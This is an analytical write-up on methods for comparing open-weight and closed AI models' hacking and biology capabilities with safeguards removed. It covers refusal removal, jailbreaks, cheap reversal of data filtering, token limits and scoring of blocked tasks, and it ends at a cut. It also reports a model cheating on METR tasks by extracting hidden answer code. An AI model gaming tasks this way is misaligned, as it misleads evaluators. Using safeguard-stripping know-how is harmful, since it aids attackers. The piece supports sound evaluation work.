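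The extra training did little to improve gpt-oss at hacking. After training on 264 practice challenges, it scored slightly higher on harder, professional-level ones it hadn't seen, but the gain was smaller than the margin of error. In five simulated networks, every model scored 0% unless it received hints. The released gpt-oss had never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. The web browser rarely helped, and the modified model didn't try to use it in 74% of its attempts.

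The model's failures came mostly from general weaknesses: it managed its time badly, mishandled tools and abandoned promising approaches too early. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively on long tasks, so a little more training in one subject didn't fix them. Three other methods of drawing out more ability improved its results by at most four percentage points. The team also estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to succeed at least once on 75% of the professional set. That many attempts might be practical for someone searching open-source code for flaws at leisure, but would be risky for an intruder trying to stay hidden on a live network.

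These hacking results shouldn't be assumed to hold for current open models. A year later, K3 completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in one of ten attempts. The environments differ, so the scores can't be compared directly, but a model that can finish long attacks may gain more from specialist training than gpt-oss did.

The team used helpful-only o3 as the baseline in biology but the ordinary o3 in hacking, where it refused only 0.7% of the time. They sensibly checked whether refusals mattered before deciding whether to remove them. But OpenAI already had a more worrying product in biology, ChatGPT Agent, which it was treating as having High capability there. Comparing gpt-oss with o3 could therefore help show that gpt-oss was below the danger threshold, but not how far it trailed the best closed models.

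### Rivals that got no extra training

The study's biggest weakness as a comparison is that only gpt-oss got the extra training, so its rivals' worst-case scores are underestimates. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge this and say they lacked the capacity to train every model. DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 also didn't have the same browsing tools as gpt-oss. On the one test where refusals were a serious problem, though, the team used jailbreaks and repeated attempts to get past them.

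They made one partial correction by testing Perplexity's Deep Research service, which appeared to use DeepSeek R1 with web search, as a stand-in for R1 with a browser. On the SecureBio tests, the modified gpt-oss still scored about 3 to 5 points higher than this stand-in. The correction removes some of the advantage from tools but none of the advantage from biology training.

The results are still useful because the imbalance is known to favor gpt-oss. If a model without the extra training matches the specially trained gpt-oss, as Kimi K2 roughly did on practical biology knowledge, it is probably at least as capable. If it scores lower, nobody can tell whether it lacks the ability or only the training. But on troubleshooting, even the original gpt-oss beat the other open models by a statistically significant margin, so the extra biology training can't explain its lead, though a difference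 in tools might.

OpenAI's conclusion that the release added little risk holds despite the unequal training, which would make gpt-oss appear to add more than it did. But the unequal training would make a ranking of the four open models from the same data unreliable.

Training every rival to the same standard could cost millions of dollars per model. A cheaper compromise would be to remove refusals from all the open models and give them the same tools, since those two steps produced most of gpt-oss's gain in biology. The evaluator could then reserve specialist training for the new model and its one or two closest rivals, whose ranking it might change.

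Even the most thorough test doesn't find the true worst case. Wallace and colleagues say they may have fallen short because their training sets were small, they had no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software, and they used simple tools. Tse and colleagues say simulated tampering gives an upper bound on what people could extract from the weights. That may be fair for attackers who only write prompts, since retraining usually gets more out of a model than prompting does. For attackers who can also retrain the model, the result is a minimum, because someone with better data could get more out of it.

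Researchers don't yet know how far above that minimum the truth lies. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists this as an open problem, noting that there is still no clear way to rigorously estimate worst-case behaviour under realistic tampering. Casper and colleagues add that researchers have concentrated on fine-tuning, although other changes, such as merging two models or compressing one, can also weaken safeguards. Testing every combination would cost too much, and nobody yet knows which ones an evaluator can safely skip.

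### What developers have tested since

Few developers have published tests like OpenAI's. Casper and colleagues reviewed the technical reports for ten of the most downloaded open-weight model families released between January and October 2025, including Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1, Gemma3 and GLM-4.5. Only OpenAI reported testing its model after deliberately tampering with it. Others may have run such tests without publishing them.

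Before releasing Inkling and Inkling-Small in 2026, Thinking Machines fine-tuned versions of both to comply with harmful requests and ran them on its tests of hacking and of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear subjects. It found that the modified models gave no new help with these tasks and remained comparable to existing open-weight models. FAR.AI, the research group behind the safety-gap study, also tested Inkling in these subjects before release.

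Thinking Machines describes this as a study of worst-case capabilities, but its published account covers only the removal of refusals and mentions no specialist training of the kind gpt-oss received. The company gives no scores and doesn't say whether it removed refusals from the comparison models. If it didn't, the comparison would tend to make Inkling look more capable than the other models, which would support the company's conclusion that the release added little. But readers can't check the size of any difference, and other evaluators can't use the result as a baseline.

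The argument that Inkling adds little also depends on its relative capability. Thinking Machines says that neither model is among the most capable available, and that people can already download models of similar or greater strength in the dangerous subjects. A developer releasing the strongest open-weight model so far couldn't make that argument, and would have more reason to do the full domain training.

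Z.AI has now endorsed this kind of test in principle. In their joint framework, Z.AI and Concordia AI call worst-case evaluation under hostile fine-tuning "a necessary step" for open-weight release. They also ask developers to repeat the affected tests after any material change to the training data, methods, tools or form of release. The second recommendation matters as much as the first for comparisons, because a worst-case score for one version is weak evidence of what a successor with better tools can do.

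### When the model never learned the subject

"Safeguards off" is clear when refusal training is the only safeguard in the weights, but ambiguous when the developer has also filtered the training data. With its refusals removed, a filtered model will attempt an answer, but it may not have learned the information needed to get it right.

OpenAI had applied two such measures to gpt-oss. It reused the filters for hazardous material that it had built for GPT-4o, and it roughly halved the text in several biology datasets. To see whether the halving had worked, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model with similar scores on general benchmarks but without the same reduction in biology data. They gave o4-mini the same training not to refuse as gpt-oss, so that refusals wouldn't affect the result. If the reduction had weakened gpt-oss, o4-mini should have done better in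 biology, but the two scored about the same.

This is a weak test of filtering, though Casper and colleagues count it as evidence against the method. A model trained on half of the biology texts can still learn most of the facts. The finding does suggest that the reduction left few gaps in gpt-oss's knowledge for an attacker to fill. In biology, an evaluator can therefore treat gpt-oss with its refusals removed as close to a model without safeguards.

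Stricter filtering, by contrast, made a model more than ten times as resistant to relearning dangerous biology as safeguards added after pretraining did in the study by O'Brien and colleagues, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*. But those safeguards cost almost nothing to undo, so undoing the filtering can still be cheap at ten times the cost. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* puts the computing cost of reversing that filter at under $100, provided the attacker already has suitable text and knows how to train a model.

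The same study measured the cost directly in protein models. The largest, with 3 billion parameters, had been trained without viral proteins. Fine-tuning on the missing proteins raised it to the level of an unfiltered model for between $47 and $79 of computing. A model with 650 million parameters cost between a sixth and a third as much. UK AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) notes that developers have sometimes justified releasing weights by pointing to filtering. At these prices, that justification depends almost entirely on whether an attacker can get the missing data. The researchers could get the viral proteins from a public database, but good text on weapons may be much harder to find.

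An attacker might not need to retrain the model, because the model can also look things up. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models did well when the prompt contained the relevant material. It is less clear whether a filtered model could find that material itself. Casper and colleagues point out that human experts search their own field better than novices do, and that nobody seems to have tested whether the same is true of large models.

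An evaluator could therefore describe at least three versions of a filtered model as having its safeguards off. In the invented benchmark of 100 tasks, the helpful-only closed model solves 60 and the open model solves 42 with its refusals removed. Suppose the open model's developer had filtered part of the subject out of the training data, so it solves only 30. It solves 37 with a search tool, and 41 after someone retrains it on the missing material.

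The closed model's lead is then 30, 23 or 19 points. The first figure reflects the knowledge in the published weights. The second applies to a user with an internet connection, and the third applies to an attacker with the right data. To keep the second comparison fair, the closed model would need the search tool too, which might raise its score above 60 and widen the gap again.

Closed models can have the same gaps. OpenAI built its filters for GPT-4o, a closed model, before it used them on gpt-oss. A developer can make a helpful-only version of a filtered model by leaving out refusal training, but that version will still lack the knowledge that was filtered out. If only one of the two models has been filtered, a low score in the filtered subject is weak evidence of which developer is ahead, since the weakness was deliberate. To find out who is ahead, an evaluator should compare the models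 in subjects that neither developer filtered.

Filtering will also matter more in some subjects than in others. Thinking Machines suggests that much dangerous biology depends on specific experimental findings that a model has to read somewhere, though it accepts that a capable enough model might work out what was removed. Casper and colleagues find that filtering has worked better for whole scientific fields than for narrow topics within them. Few developers publish how much they filtered or how, so when an open model fails a biology question, an outside evaluator often can't tell whether it was never taught the answer or isn't capable enough to work it out. An easy way to start finding out is to give the model the relevant papers and ask again.

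## Matching effort and checking for damage

Once both models are in the chosen configurations, the evaluator still has to decide how hard to try with each. Taking the safeguards off both sides doesn't make a test fair if one model then gets better prompts, more suitable software, extra training or a larger computing budget. Suppose that, with ideal effort, each model would score *u* points more than it does in the test. Then:

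measured gap = true gap − *u*(closed) + *u*(open)

In the invented benchmark, the closed model solves 60 tasks and the open model solves 42 with its refusals removed. If better elicitation would add 2 tasks to the closed model's score and 6 to the open model's, the true gap is 14 tasks rather than the measured 18.

Evaluators can match effort in two ways. Equal spending means giving both models the same tokens, money or engineering time. It is easy to verify and suits a buyer or an attacker with a fixed budget. Equal closeness means trying to bring both models equally near their best, so that the two values of *u* cancel. This is better for judging which model is more capable, but nobody knows a model's true best, so evaluators have to look for signs that it is near, such as a score that has stopped rising as the budget grows.

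AISI writes that its setup "likely slightly underestimates" what open-weight models can do, because it didn't pursue specific elicitation for them. In the formula, this means *u*(open) is above zero. That alone doesn't show that AISI overstated the gap, since a general-purpose setup probably underestimates closed models a little too. But the strongest models AISI has tested since 2023 have all been closed, so it has probably had more chance to adapt its methods to them.

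### Limits on tokens and messages

A limit on tokens or messages ends an agent's attempt even if the agent was making progress. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint project with the security company Irregular, agents solved about 8% of the institute's hacking tasks only after the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of points.

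That pattern allows a rough estimate of how many points a model that uses many tokens loses under a shared limit. If each doubling of the token budget adds *b* points, a model that needs *k* times as many tokens to make the same progress loses *b* × log₂ *k* points. For example, AISI describes a model that solves 5% of tasks with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million, a gain of 25 points over 4.6 doublings, or about 5.4 points each. A model needing twice as many tokens would score about 5 points lower at the same limit, and would make up the difference if its budget doubled.

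A tight token limit can also favour the weaker model. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that newer models gain more from extra tokens than older ones. With a limit of 2.5 million tokens, one recent model had an 80% success rate on tasks that take a skilled person about 40 minutes. With 50 million tokens, it had the same success rate on tasks that take about four hours. If the closed model gains more from extra tokens than the open one, a low limit understates its lead.

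McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, check whether a token limit was high enough by measuring how fast scores were still rising. They divide the points gained over the last doubling of the budget by log₁₀ 2, which gives the rate of improvement per tenfold increase, and call a curve flat if that rate is below one point. A score that rose from 40 to 41 over the last doubling was still improving at 3.3 points per tenfold increase, so 41 isn't the model's best score. On AISI's short hacking tasks, all ten models they studied were still improving at 50 million tokens. All ten were closed, but an evaluator could report this rate for both the open and closed models in a comparison.

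The clearest evidence that a limit can distort a comparison comes from defensive work. Garg, Gottumukkala and colleagues (2026), in *Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights*, tested 19 open-weight and seven closed models on writing rules that detect intrusions. The benchmark normally stops an agent after 70 messages and scores the whole task as zero, even if the agent had already passed some stages. DeepSeek's V4-Flash hit this limit on 12 of the 50 tasks. With a looser limit, its average score rose from 0.51 to 0.62.

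Raising the limit from 70 to 300 messages mattered less at the top of the ranking. At 70 messages, the open-weight Kimi K3 led the best closed model by 0.01, too little to separate them. With up to 300 messages, the open-weight GLM-5.3-Flash scored 0.74 and the best closed model, Grok 4.6, scored 0.71. But another run of GLM-5.3-Flash scored 0.70, and Garg and colleagues claim only that the best open and closed models are level. The 70-message limit gave seriously misleading scores for particular models, but it didn't change that conclusion.

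### Whether limits held back GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3

The evidence suggests that running out of tokens wasn't why GLM-5.2 fell behind in AISI's hacking tests. On the short tasks, the closed models that matched it at 2.5 million tokens were still its closest matches when AISI allowed 50 million and used a larger set of tasks. On the simulated company network, GLM-5.2 reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens than any other model and kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11, then stalled. If its only problem had been needing more tokens, it would have progressed slowly throughout.

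Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* (2026) reports similar results from separate tests of short technical tasks, multi-stage attacks and open-ended research on real software. GLM-5.2 did best on the short tasks, where its technical depth was comparable to that of Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. It solved none of the multi-stage attacks, although it often completed the reconnaissance or an early break-in. Irregular concluded that the model's main weakness was in sustaining a long chain of dependent steps.

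It is less clear whether the token limit held back Kimi K3, which could use 100 million tokens in each attempt at the simulated network attack. The joint UK AISI/CAISI assessment doesn't show whether K3 was still making progress at that point. No model AISI had tested could finish the attack with fewer than 30 million tokens, and three of the five closed models McFadyen and colleagues examined were still improving at 100 million. K3 might therefore have gone further with a higher limit.

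Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that K3 was the first open-weight model the company had seen solve one of its many-stage attacks, though K3 solved none of the open-ended research problems. Irregular attributed the remaining gap between K3 and the best closed models more to reliability and efficiency over long tasks than to basic security knowledge. A larger token budget can compensate for poor efficiency, so a token limit could have widened the gap. Irregular doesn't state the token limits for either model, so readers can't tell whether an attack failed or the test cut it short.

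### What counts as the same budget

A budget of a million tokens can allow very different amounts of work, depending on how the evaluator counts them. An agent normally re-reads the record of its earlier steps before each new one, so most of the tokens it processes are repeats. AISI's researchers count every token. For some of its tests, CAISI uses a weighted total in which tokens the model writes count fully, new input tokens count 25%, and repeated input tokens count 2%.

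In a hypothetical example, two agents write the same amount of text and read the same amount of new material, but one works in many short steps and the other in fewer, longer ones.

| | 200 short steps | 100 long steps |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens written | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| New tokens read from tools | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| All tokens, counting repeats | 20 million | 10 million |
| CAISI's weighted total | about 520,000 | about 320,000 |

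The agent that takes short steps uses twice the budget under the first method and about 1.6 times the budget under the second. It would also use twice the budget under a limit on messages. None of these units is neutral, so a comparison should state which unit it used and how many attempts on each side hit the limit.

Matching models by tokens also leaves their costs unequal. At advertised prices, a 100-million-token run on the simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, according to AISI. For $85, an attacker could run GLM-5.2 for about 185 million tokens or V4-Pro for about 7 billion. But extra tokens help only while a model is still making progress. V4-Pro got less far than the closed Sonnet 4.5, whose progress had levelled off before 100 million tokens, so billions more might have achieved very little.

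Irregular has proposed choosing the limit by cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. This cost is high when the limit is too tight for attempts to finish, falls as the limit rises, and rises again once most of the extra money is spent on attempts that have already gone wrong. Setting each model's limit where its cost per success is lowest avoids penalising slow models. This works well for finding an economical budget, but it can miss successes on the hardest tasks, which models solve only late and at great expense.

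### Prompts and agent software

A small change in instructions can decide a close comparison. For its mathematics tests, CAISI used a prompt from Z.AI that asks for an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence score. Without that prompt, scores were 5–10% lower. GLM-5.2 scored between 95.5% and 98.6% on the three competitions, near the closed models' scores. If those scores had stayed the same, a drop of that size would have put GLM-5.2 clearly last of the four models in every competition.

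The developer's recommended prompt is a sensible default because the developer has already done some of the elicitation. Any further tuning needs precautions, since an evaluator who keeps adjusting a prompt on the test questions will end up fitting it to those questions. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends trying settings on one part of a benchmark and reporting results only from another, typically 20–30% of the items. It also asks evaluators to record the settings they tried and rejected, which would show whether one model received far more tuning than the other.

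The software around the model, often called a scaffold or harness, can matter even more. It gives the model its task, runs its tools and controls when it stops. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites independent tests on SWE-bench Verified in which changing only the software moved GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and the open-weight Kimi K2 Thinking's by 15. On a related benchmark, adding one search tool reversed the ranking of the open-weight MiniMax 2.5 and Claude Opus 4.6.

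Giving every model the same software doesn't fully solve this. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026), which tested models on general assistant tasks, found that the same software change helped some models more than others. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) found that one change increased one Claude model's lead over another from one task to three, though the test had only 15 tasks.

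*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) found that a change of software affects models' ranking less than their scores, and argues that it is hard to build a program that lifts a weak model above a much stronger one on difficult tasks. Software is therefore a plausible explanation for a small gap but not for a very large one. GLM-5.2 trails Opus 4.8 by 9 points on CTF-Archive, which is less than the swing reported for Kimi K2 Thinking, although that swing was on a different benchmark. GLM-5.2 trails Mythos Preview by 36 points on ExploitBench, which is far more than that swing.

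CAISI ran its agent tests with one general-purpose program for all models. A second program would have shown how much the gaps between models depended on the choice of program. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) recommends testing the same models in several programs when the aim is to judge the models themselves. An evaluator judging a product should use the software that comes with it.

Effort is hardest to match when a developer tests its own model against rivals. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.AI reported that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known software flaws, beating Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Z.AI had trained the model specifically to find vulnerabilities, and the released weights reflect that training, so it counts as a real gain in capability. But a developer knows which settings suit its own model and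 has little reason to search as hard for a competitor's. In hacking tests, it may also leave the competitor's classifiers on.

### Number formats and faulty copies

With open-weight models, there is a further risk that the evaluator runs them incorrectly. A model's weights are often stored as 16-bit numbers. Rounding them to 8 bits, a form of compression called quantisation, halves the memory they need. For GLM-5.2, which has about 750 billion parameters, this reduces memory from roughly 1.5 terabytes to 750 gigabytes. This can make a test affordable, but it may also make the model less capable.

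CAISI ran the 8-bit version of GLM-5.2 because Z.AI appeared to serve the same version to its own users. To check for errors, it reproduced the developer's published scores on GPQA Diamond and on AIME 2026, a mathematics competition. This check can also catch errors unrelated to rounding, such as wrongly formatted text or a bug in the software that runs the model. The International Network recommends the same comparison for any model, since commercial hosts can also serve a degraded copy.

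Matching the developer's scores is good evidence that nothing is badly wrong, but both of CAISI's checks used self-contained questions. Such questions could miss a fault that appears only after hundreds of steps, when the model has a long record to track. For an agent test, reproducing one of the developer's agent scores as well would help. An evaluator who can't run the full-precision model could still compare the two formats on a small sample through a host that offers both.

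### Damage from removing refusals

Changing a model to stop it refusing can also make it less capable overall. Its "safeguards-off" score then understates what the original weights could do. This error mainly affects the open model, because evaluators usually modify that one themselves.

The measured loss depends on how the evaluator removes refusals and checks for damage. When Dombrowski and colleagues used further training on Llama models, the quality of answers to harmless trivia questions typically fell by 10 to 30 percentage points, with smaller losses in larger models. Editing the weights directly caused almost no loss. The study's multiple-choice test would not have revealed the damage from further training.

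Direct editing can still damage a model's capabilities. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) tested four models on competition mathematics, graduate-level science questions and hard reasoning puzzles before and after such an edit. The edited models did worse in all but two comparisons, typically losing 5–30% of their original score. By contrast, *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* (2026) found very little loss in six models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. On 1,000 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the largest fall was from 74.7% to 72.6%, and four of the six models scored slightly higher after editing.

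Differences between the tests may explain much of the disagreement. The MMLU run allowed each model at most four tokens per answer, enough to choose a letter but not to reason. The larger losses were on problems that need many steps. *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods* (2025) gives a reason to expect this pattern: in a long calculation, a small disturbance can spread through the later steps and spoil the result. Hacking tasks are longer still, so a good MMLU score is weak evidence that a modified model is fit for a hacking benchmark.

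Evaluators can sometimes jailbreak a closed model instead, but this can lower its performance too. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models, using harmless biology questions. More capable models lost less performance, and the loss was minimal for Opus 4.6 at its highest reasoning setting. The loss persisted on tasks that needed a lot of reasoning, and a preliminary test with agents also showed a substantial loss. A jailbroken model's score is therefore a lower bound on its capability, and a version from the developer that doesn't refuse is a better basis for comparison.

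### Checking before and after

An evaluator can detect damage by running the same harmless tasks on the model before and after removing its refusals, with identical settings. The tasks should resemble the dangerous ones in length, tools and reasoning. Rewriting or debugging ordinary software could serve for a hacking test, and troubleshooting a safe laboratory procedure for a biology test. The original model must not refuse any of these tasks, or the change in score will reflect both the damage and the effect of removing refusals.

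Suppose the open model in the invented benchmark solves 50 harmless programming tasks before the change and 45 afterwards, a loss of 10%. If the change also lowered its score on the main test by 10%, it would have solved about 47 tasks without the damage instead of 42, and the closed model's lead would shrink from 18 points to 13. The evaluator can't be sure the loss is the same on both tests, so it is better to publish the measured score and the loss than to replace the score with a corrected one.

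Small capability losses are hard to measure. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026) compared modified models with their originals on five benchmarks and reports that differences of one or two points were within the noise. An evaluator would need about 3,750 questions to detect a two-point loss on a test where the model gets about 75% right, if the original and modified models' mistakes were unrelated. The number is lower in practice because both models answer the same questions, but 100 long agent tasks would still be too few to detect anything but a large loss.

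If the check finds serious damage, the evaluator should try a less harmful method or another published copy of the modified model. The evaluator can also use the released model's result on every task it seriously attempts, and the modified model's result only where the original refuses. This rule needs to be fixed in advance, because picking the better of two results for each task would let chance inflate the score. For a model like GLM-5.2, which rarely refuses hacking tasks, removing refusals could distort the measurement more than leaving them in.

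The same check is useful for a closed model's helpful-only version, which may also differ from the released one in ways unrelated to refusals. For example, it may come from an earlier snapshot or have had less training in using tools. Harmless tasks rarely trigger safeguards, so a large difference between the two versions on those tasks would suggest some other change in the model. Even two test versions with the same name can differ. AISI received two snapshots of Mythos Preview, and McFadyen and colleagues note that the newer one was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated attacks.

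## Counting refusals and blocked tasks

Even when both models are set up carefully, some attempts will end without a real answer because the model refused or a classifier blocked it. The evaluator still has to score those attempts, and the scoring rule can matter more than the prompts or the software.

### Failed, dropped or retried

| Rule for a refused task | What the score estimates | How it can mislead |
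|---|---|---|
| Count it as failed | What users of that configuration get | An unwilling model looks incapable |
| Drop it | Success on the tasks the model attempts | The remaining tasks may be easier or harder than the full set |
| Retry until the model answers | What a persistent user gets | The score hides the refusals, and retries may give one model extra chances |

Counting refusals as failures makes sense for measuring how useful a model is to customers, who get nothing from a blocked request. But it can badly understate the model's capability. The released version of gpt-oss scored zero on one biology test because it refused to answer, and a model that knew no biology would have received the same score.

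Dropping refused tasks can mean that models are scored on different tasks. If a classifier blocks the closed model on the 30 hardest of 100 tasks, the closed model's score covers only the 70 easiest, while the open model's score covers all 100. Evaluators can avoid this by dropping the same tasks for both models. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, Agents' Last Exam made one such comparison, using only the tasks that Fable 5 had finished without help from Opus 4.8. Dropping the same tasks makes the comparison fairer but narrower, and in a test of dangerous skills the missing tasks may be the ones that matter most.

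Retrying works when refusals are occasional. DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused AISI's hacking tasks, mostly in reverse engineering (working out how a program operates without its source code), but a few repeat attempts got past the refusals. If a model refuses at random half the time, the chance that it refuses five attempts in a row is only 3%, but this rises to about 90% if it refuses 98% of the time.

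Some closed models are in that second position. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's flagship model in July 2026, completed 1.5% of an internal set of advanced hacking requests. Removing the system-level safeguards raised this only to 2.0%, because the model was still trained to refuse. Repeating such requests on a public service could also get the tester's account banned.

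A retry should replace only a refused attempt. If the evaluator also repeats tasks that the model tried and failed, that model gets more chances than its rival. The retry should use the same wording, since rewording a request until the model complies is a jailbreak and changes what the test measures.

METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI agents, faced a similar choice about how to count cheating. It estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated, in one case by extracting hidden source code that described the expected answer. Its time horizon was about 11 hours when METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours when it dropped those attempts and over 270 hours when it counted them as successes. Dropping them left no data for several of the most informative long tasks, and the 95% confidence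 interval for the 71-hour estimate ran from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considers none of the three figures robust. A hacking benchmark would lose data in the same way if a classifier blocked the longest tasks and evaluators dropped the blocked attempts.

### The range of possible scores

An evaluator who can't test the closed model without safeguards can still work out the lowest and highest scores it could have achieved. Suppose a benchmark has *n* tasks, the model solves *s* of them, and safeguards block *m*. Without safeguards, the model would have solved somewhere between none and all of the blocked tasks, so:

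*s*/*n* ≤ score without safeguards ≤ (*s* + *m*)/*n*

In the invented benchmark, the closed model's public service solves 42 of 100 tasks and its safeguards block 30. Its score without safeguards therefore lies between 42% and 72%. Dropping the blocked tasks gives 42/70, or 60%, which assumes the model would also have solved 60% of the blocked tasks. That assumption is correct here because all the tasks are equally hard.

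Because the closed model's score is a range, so is its lead over the open model. Against the open model with refusals removed, which solves 42 tasks, the lead is between 0 and 30 points. Against the open model with further training, which solves 50, it is between −8 and +22, so the range alone doesn't show which model is ahead. But the closed model would tie by solving only eight of the 30 blocked tasks, or 27%. It solved 60% of the others, so the open model could be ahead only if the closed model found the blocked tasks much harder. Sampling error widens all these ranges.

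Vals AI's results for Fable 5.1 show how much the range can vary in practice. The last two columns below are calculated from the model's scores with and without help from the older Claude models. In the invented row, an older model solves 12 of the 30 blocked tasks.

| Test | Tasks blocked or passed on | Counted as failed | Older models' help counted | Dropped | Possible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
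| Invented benchmark | 30 of 100 | 42% | 54% | 60% | 42–72% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 23 of 267 | 79.0% | 85.0% | 86.5% | 79.0–87.6% |
| SRE Bench | 195 of 262 | 10.7% | 22.9% | 41.8% | 10.7–85.1% |

The width of the range is the share of tasks that the safeguards affected. On Terminal-Bench it is under 9 points, which is narrow enough for many comparisons. On SRE Bench it is 74 points, which is consistent with almost any conclusion about the weights. Readers can calculate the range only if the evaluator publishes the number of blocked tasks along with the score.

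### Why blocked tasks may not be typical

Dropping blocked tasks from the score can overstate a model's capability, because classifiers don't block tasks at random. In a hacking test, a classifier might allow a request to explain some code but block a request to turn a flaw in that code into a working attack. If writing attacks is harder than explaining code, the remaining tasks are easier than the full set.

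Longer tasks also give a classifier more chances to interrupt the model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes classifiers that monitor the model's internal activity and can stop an unsafe answer while the model is still producing it. The biology software company LatchBio found that on several of its benchmarks, most of Fable 5.1's refusals came after the model had begun its analysis. The median refusal of this kind came after about 1,900 tokens and four commands.

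If each step has a 2% chance of triggering the classifier, a 10-step task avoids being blocked 82% of the time, but a 50-step task only 36% of the time. Suppose a benchmark has 50 tasks of each length, and the model without safeguards would solve 80% of the short ones and 40% of the long ones. Its true score is 60%, but dropping the blocked tasks would raise it to about 68%, because most of the remaining tasks are short.

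Dropping blocked attempts can also cause the opposite error, making a model look less capable than it is. A model that is close to a working attack may produce more alarming text than one that is making no progress, so a classifier could stop the most promising attempts and let the failing ones finish.

One way to check whether the blocked tasks were unusually hard is to test a model that attempts every task. Agents' Last Exam gives a rough example. GPT-5.5 scored 23.8% on the tasks that Fable 5 finished alone and 24.0% on the full set, so the tasks on which Opus 4.8 took over don't seem to have been unusually hard, and dropping them was probably reasonable. The published figures aren't fully consistent, though. Fable 5 reportedly refused about 35% of the tasks, but its scores of 22.8% on the tasks it finished alone, 17.6% on those where Opus 4.8 took over and 22.0% overall imply a share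 close to 15%.

If the benchmark grades its tasks by difficulty, as AISI's does, the evaluator can also estimate the success rate at each level separately. Suppose the 70 tasks that weren't blocked in the invented benchmark were half easy and half hard, and the closed model solved 28 of the 35 easy ones and 14 of the 35 hard ones. If all 30 blocked tasks were hard, the best guess is that it would have solved 40% of them, or 12. Its estimated score without safeguards would then be 54% instead of 60%.

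Refusals have to be counted on the benchmark that produced the score, because a refusal rate from another test is a poor substitute. With system-level safeguards off, GPT-5.6 Sol completed only 2.0% of OpenAI's advanced hacking requests. But on ExploitBench, with the same access and the standard limit of 300 turns, it did better than the version OpenAI had specially trained for security work. The same model can refuse nearly every request in one set and attempt most of another, perhaps because of how the requests are worded.

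### When another model answers

Letting an older model answer the blocked requests gives a full set of results, but the score then combines the performance of two models. How misleading that score is depends on how well the older model does on the test.

On GPQA Diamond, Fable 5 scored 93.18% with Opus 4.8's help. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) lists 94.1% for Mythos 5, which has the same weights. The combined score was a good estimate of what the weights can do only because Opus 4.8 scores 92% on this test by itself. On ExploitBench, Mythos 5 scores 78% and Opus 4.8 scores 40%, so the same method could understate Mythos 5's ability by almost half.

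BestHub's *How Fable 5 Refused All 200 Questions Yet Still Ranked First* reports an extreme case in which Fable 5 refused every task in the programming benchmark ProgramBench but still came first. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* also gives a fallback rate of 100% for this test. Dropping the refused tasks would leave nothing to score, and Fable 5's weights alone could score anywhere from 0% to 100%. If the older model, Opus 4.8, answered every task, it earned the first-place ranking.

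An overall average can hide the effect of refusals. Counting Fable 5's refusals as failures lowered its GPQA score by almost 38 points, but lowered its score on the Vals Index, which combines several tests, only from 75.14% to 74.92%. The affected tests aren't all about dangerous subjects. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* lists MMLU Pro and MMMU, two broad tests of knowledge and reasoning, among the main tests where Opus 4.8 had to answer in Fable 5's place.

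Some evaluators leave the model out instead. OpenAI omitted Fable 5 from its results on GeneBench Pro, a test of long genomics analyses, because the model refused most of the questions. This avoids publishing a near-zero score that readers could mistake for a lack of ability. But GPT-5.6 Sol's top score of 28.7% shows only that it leads the models that answered.

### SaferAI's unfinished benchmark

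In SaferAI's evaluation, which The Next Web reported from TechCrunch's coverage, GLM-5.2 refused nothing, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused too often for SaferAI to finish the hacking benchmark. None of the scoring rules would have made a hacking comparison between the two reliable. Counting refusals as failures would have put GLM-5.2 well ahead, whatever Opus 4.7 can do. Dropping the refused tasks would have left too few, and retrying helps little when a model refuses consistently. GLM-5.2's score needs no correction for refusals, but the possible range for Opus 4.7's score would cover much of the scale.

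SaferAI's estimate that GLM-5.2 is only a few months behind must therefore be based largely on other evidence. The estimate is still plausible, because AISI and CAISI found similar lags in their own hacking tests.

SaferAI considered the refusals a result too. "The frontier of capability is not the frontier of risk," said its director, Henry Papadatos. A user who wants help with an attack gets it from GLM-5.2 but not from Opus 4.7, even if Opus 4.7 is better at hacking.

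### Z.AI's claim to have beaten Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol

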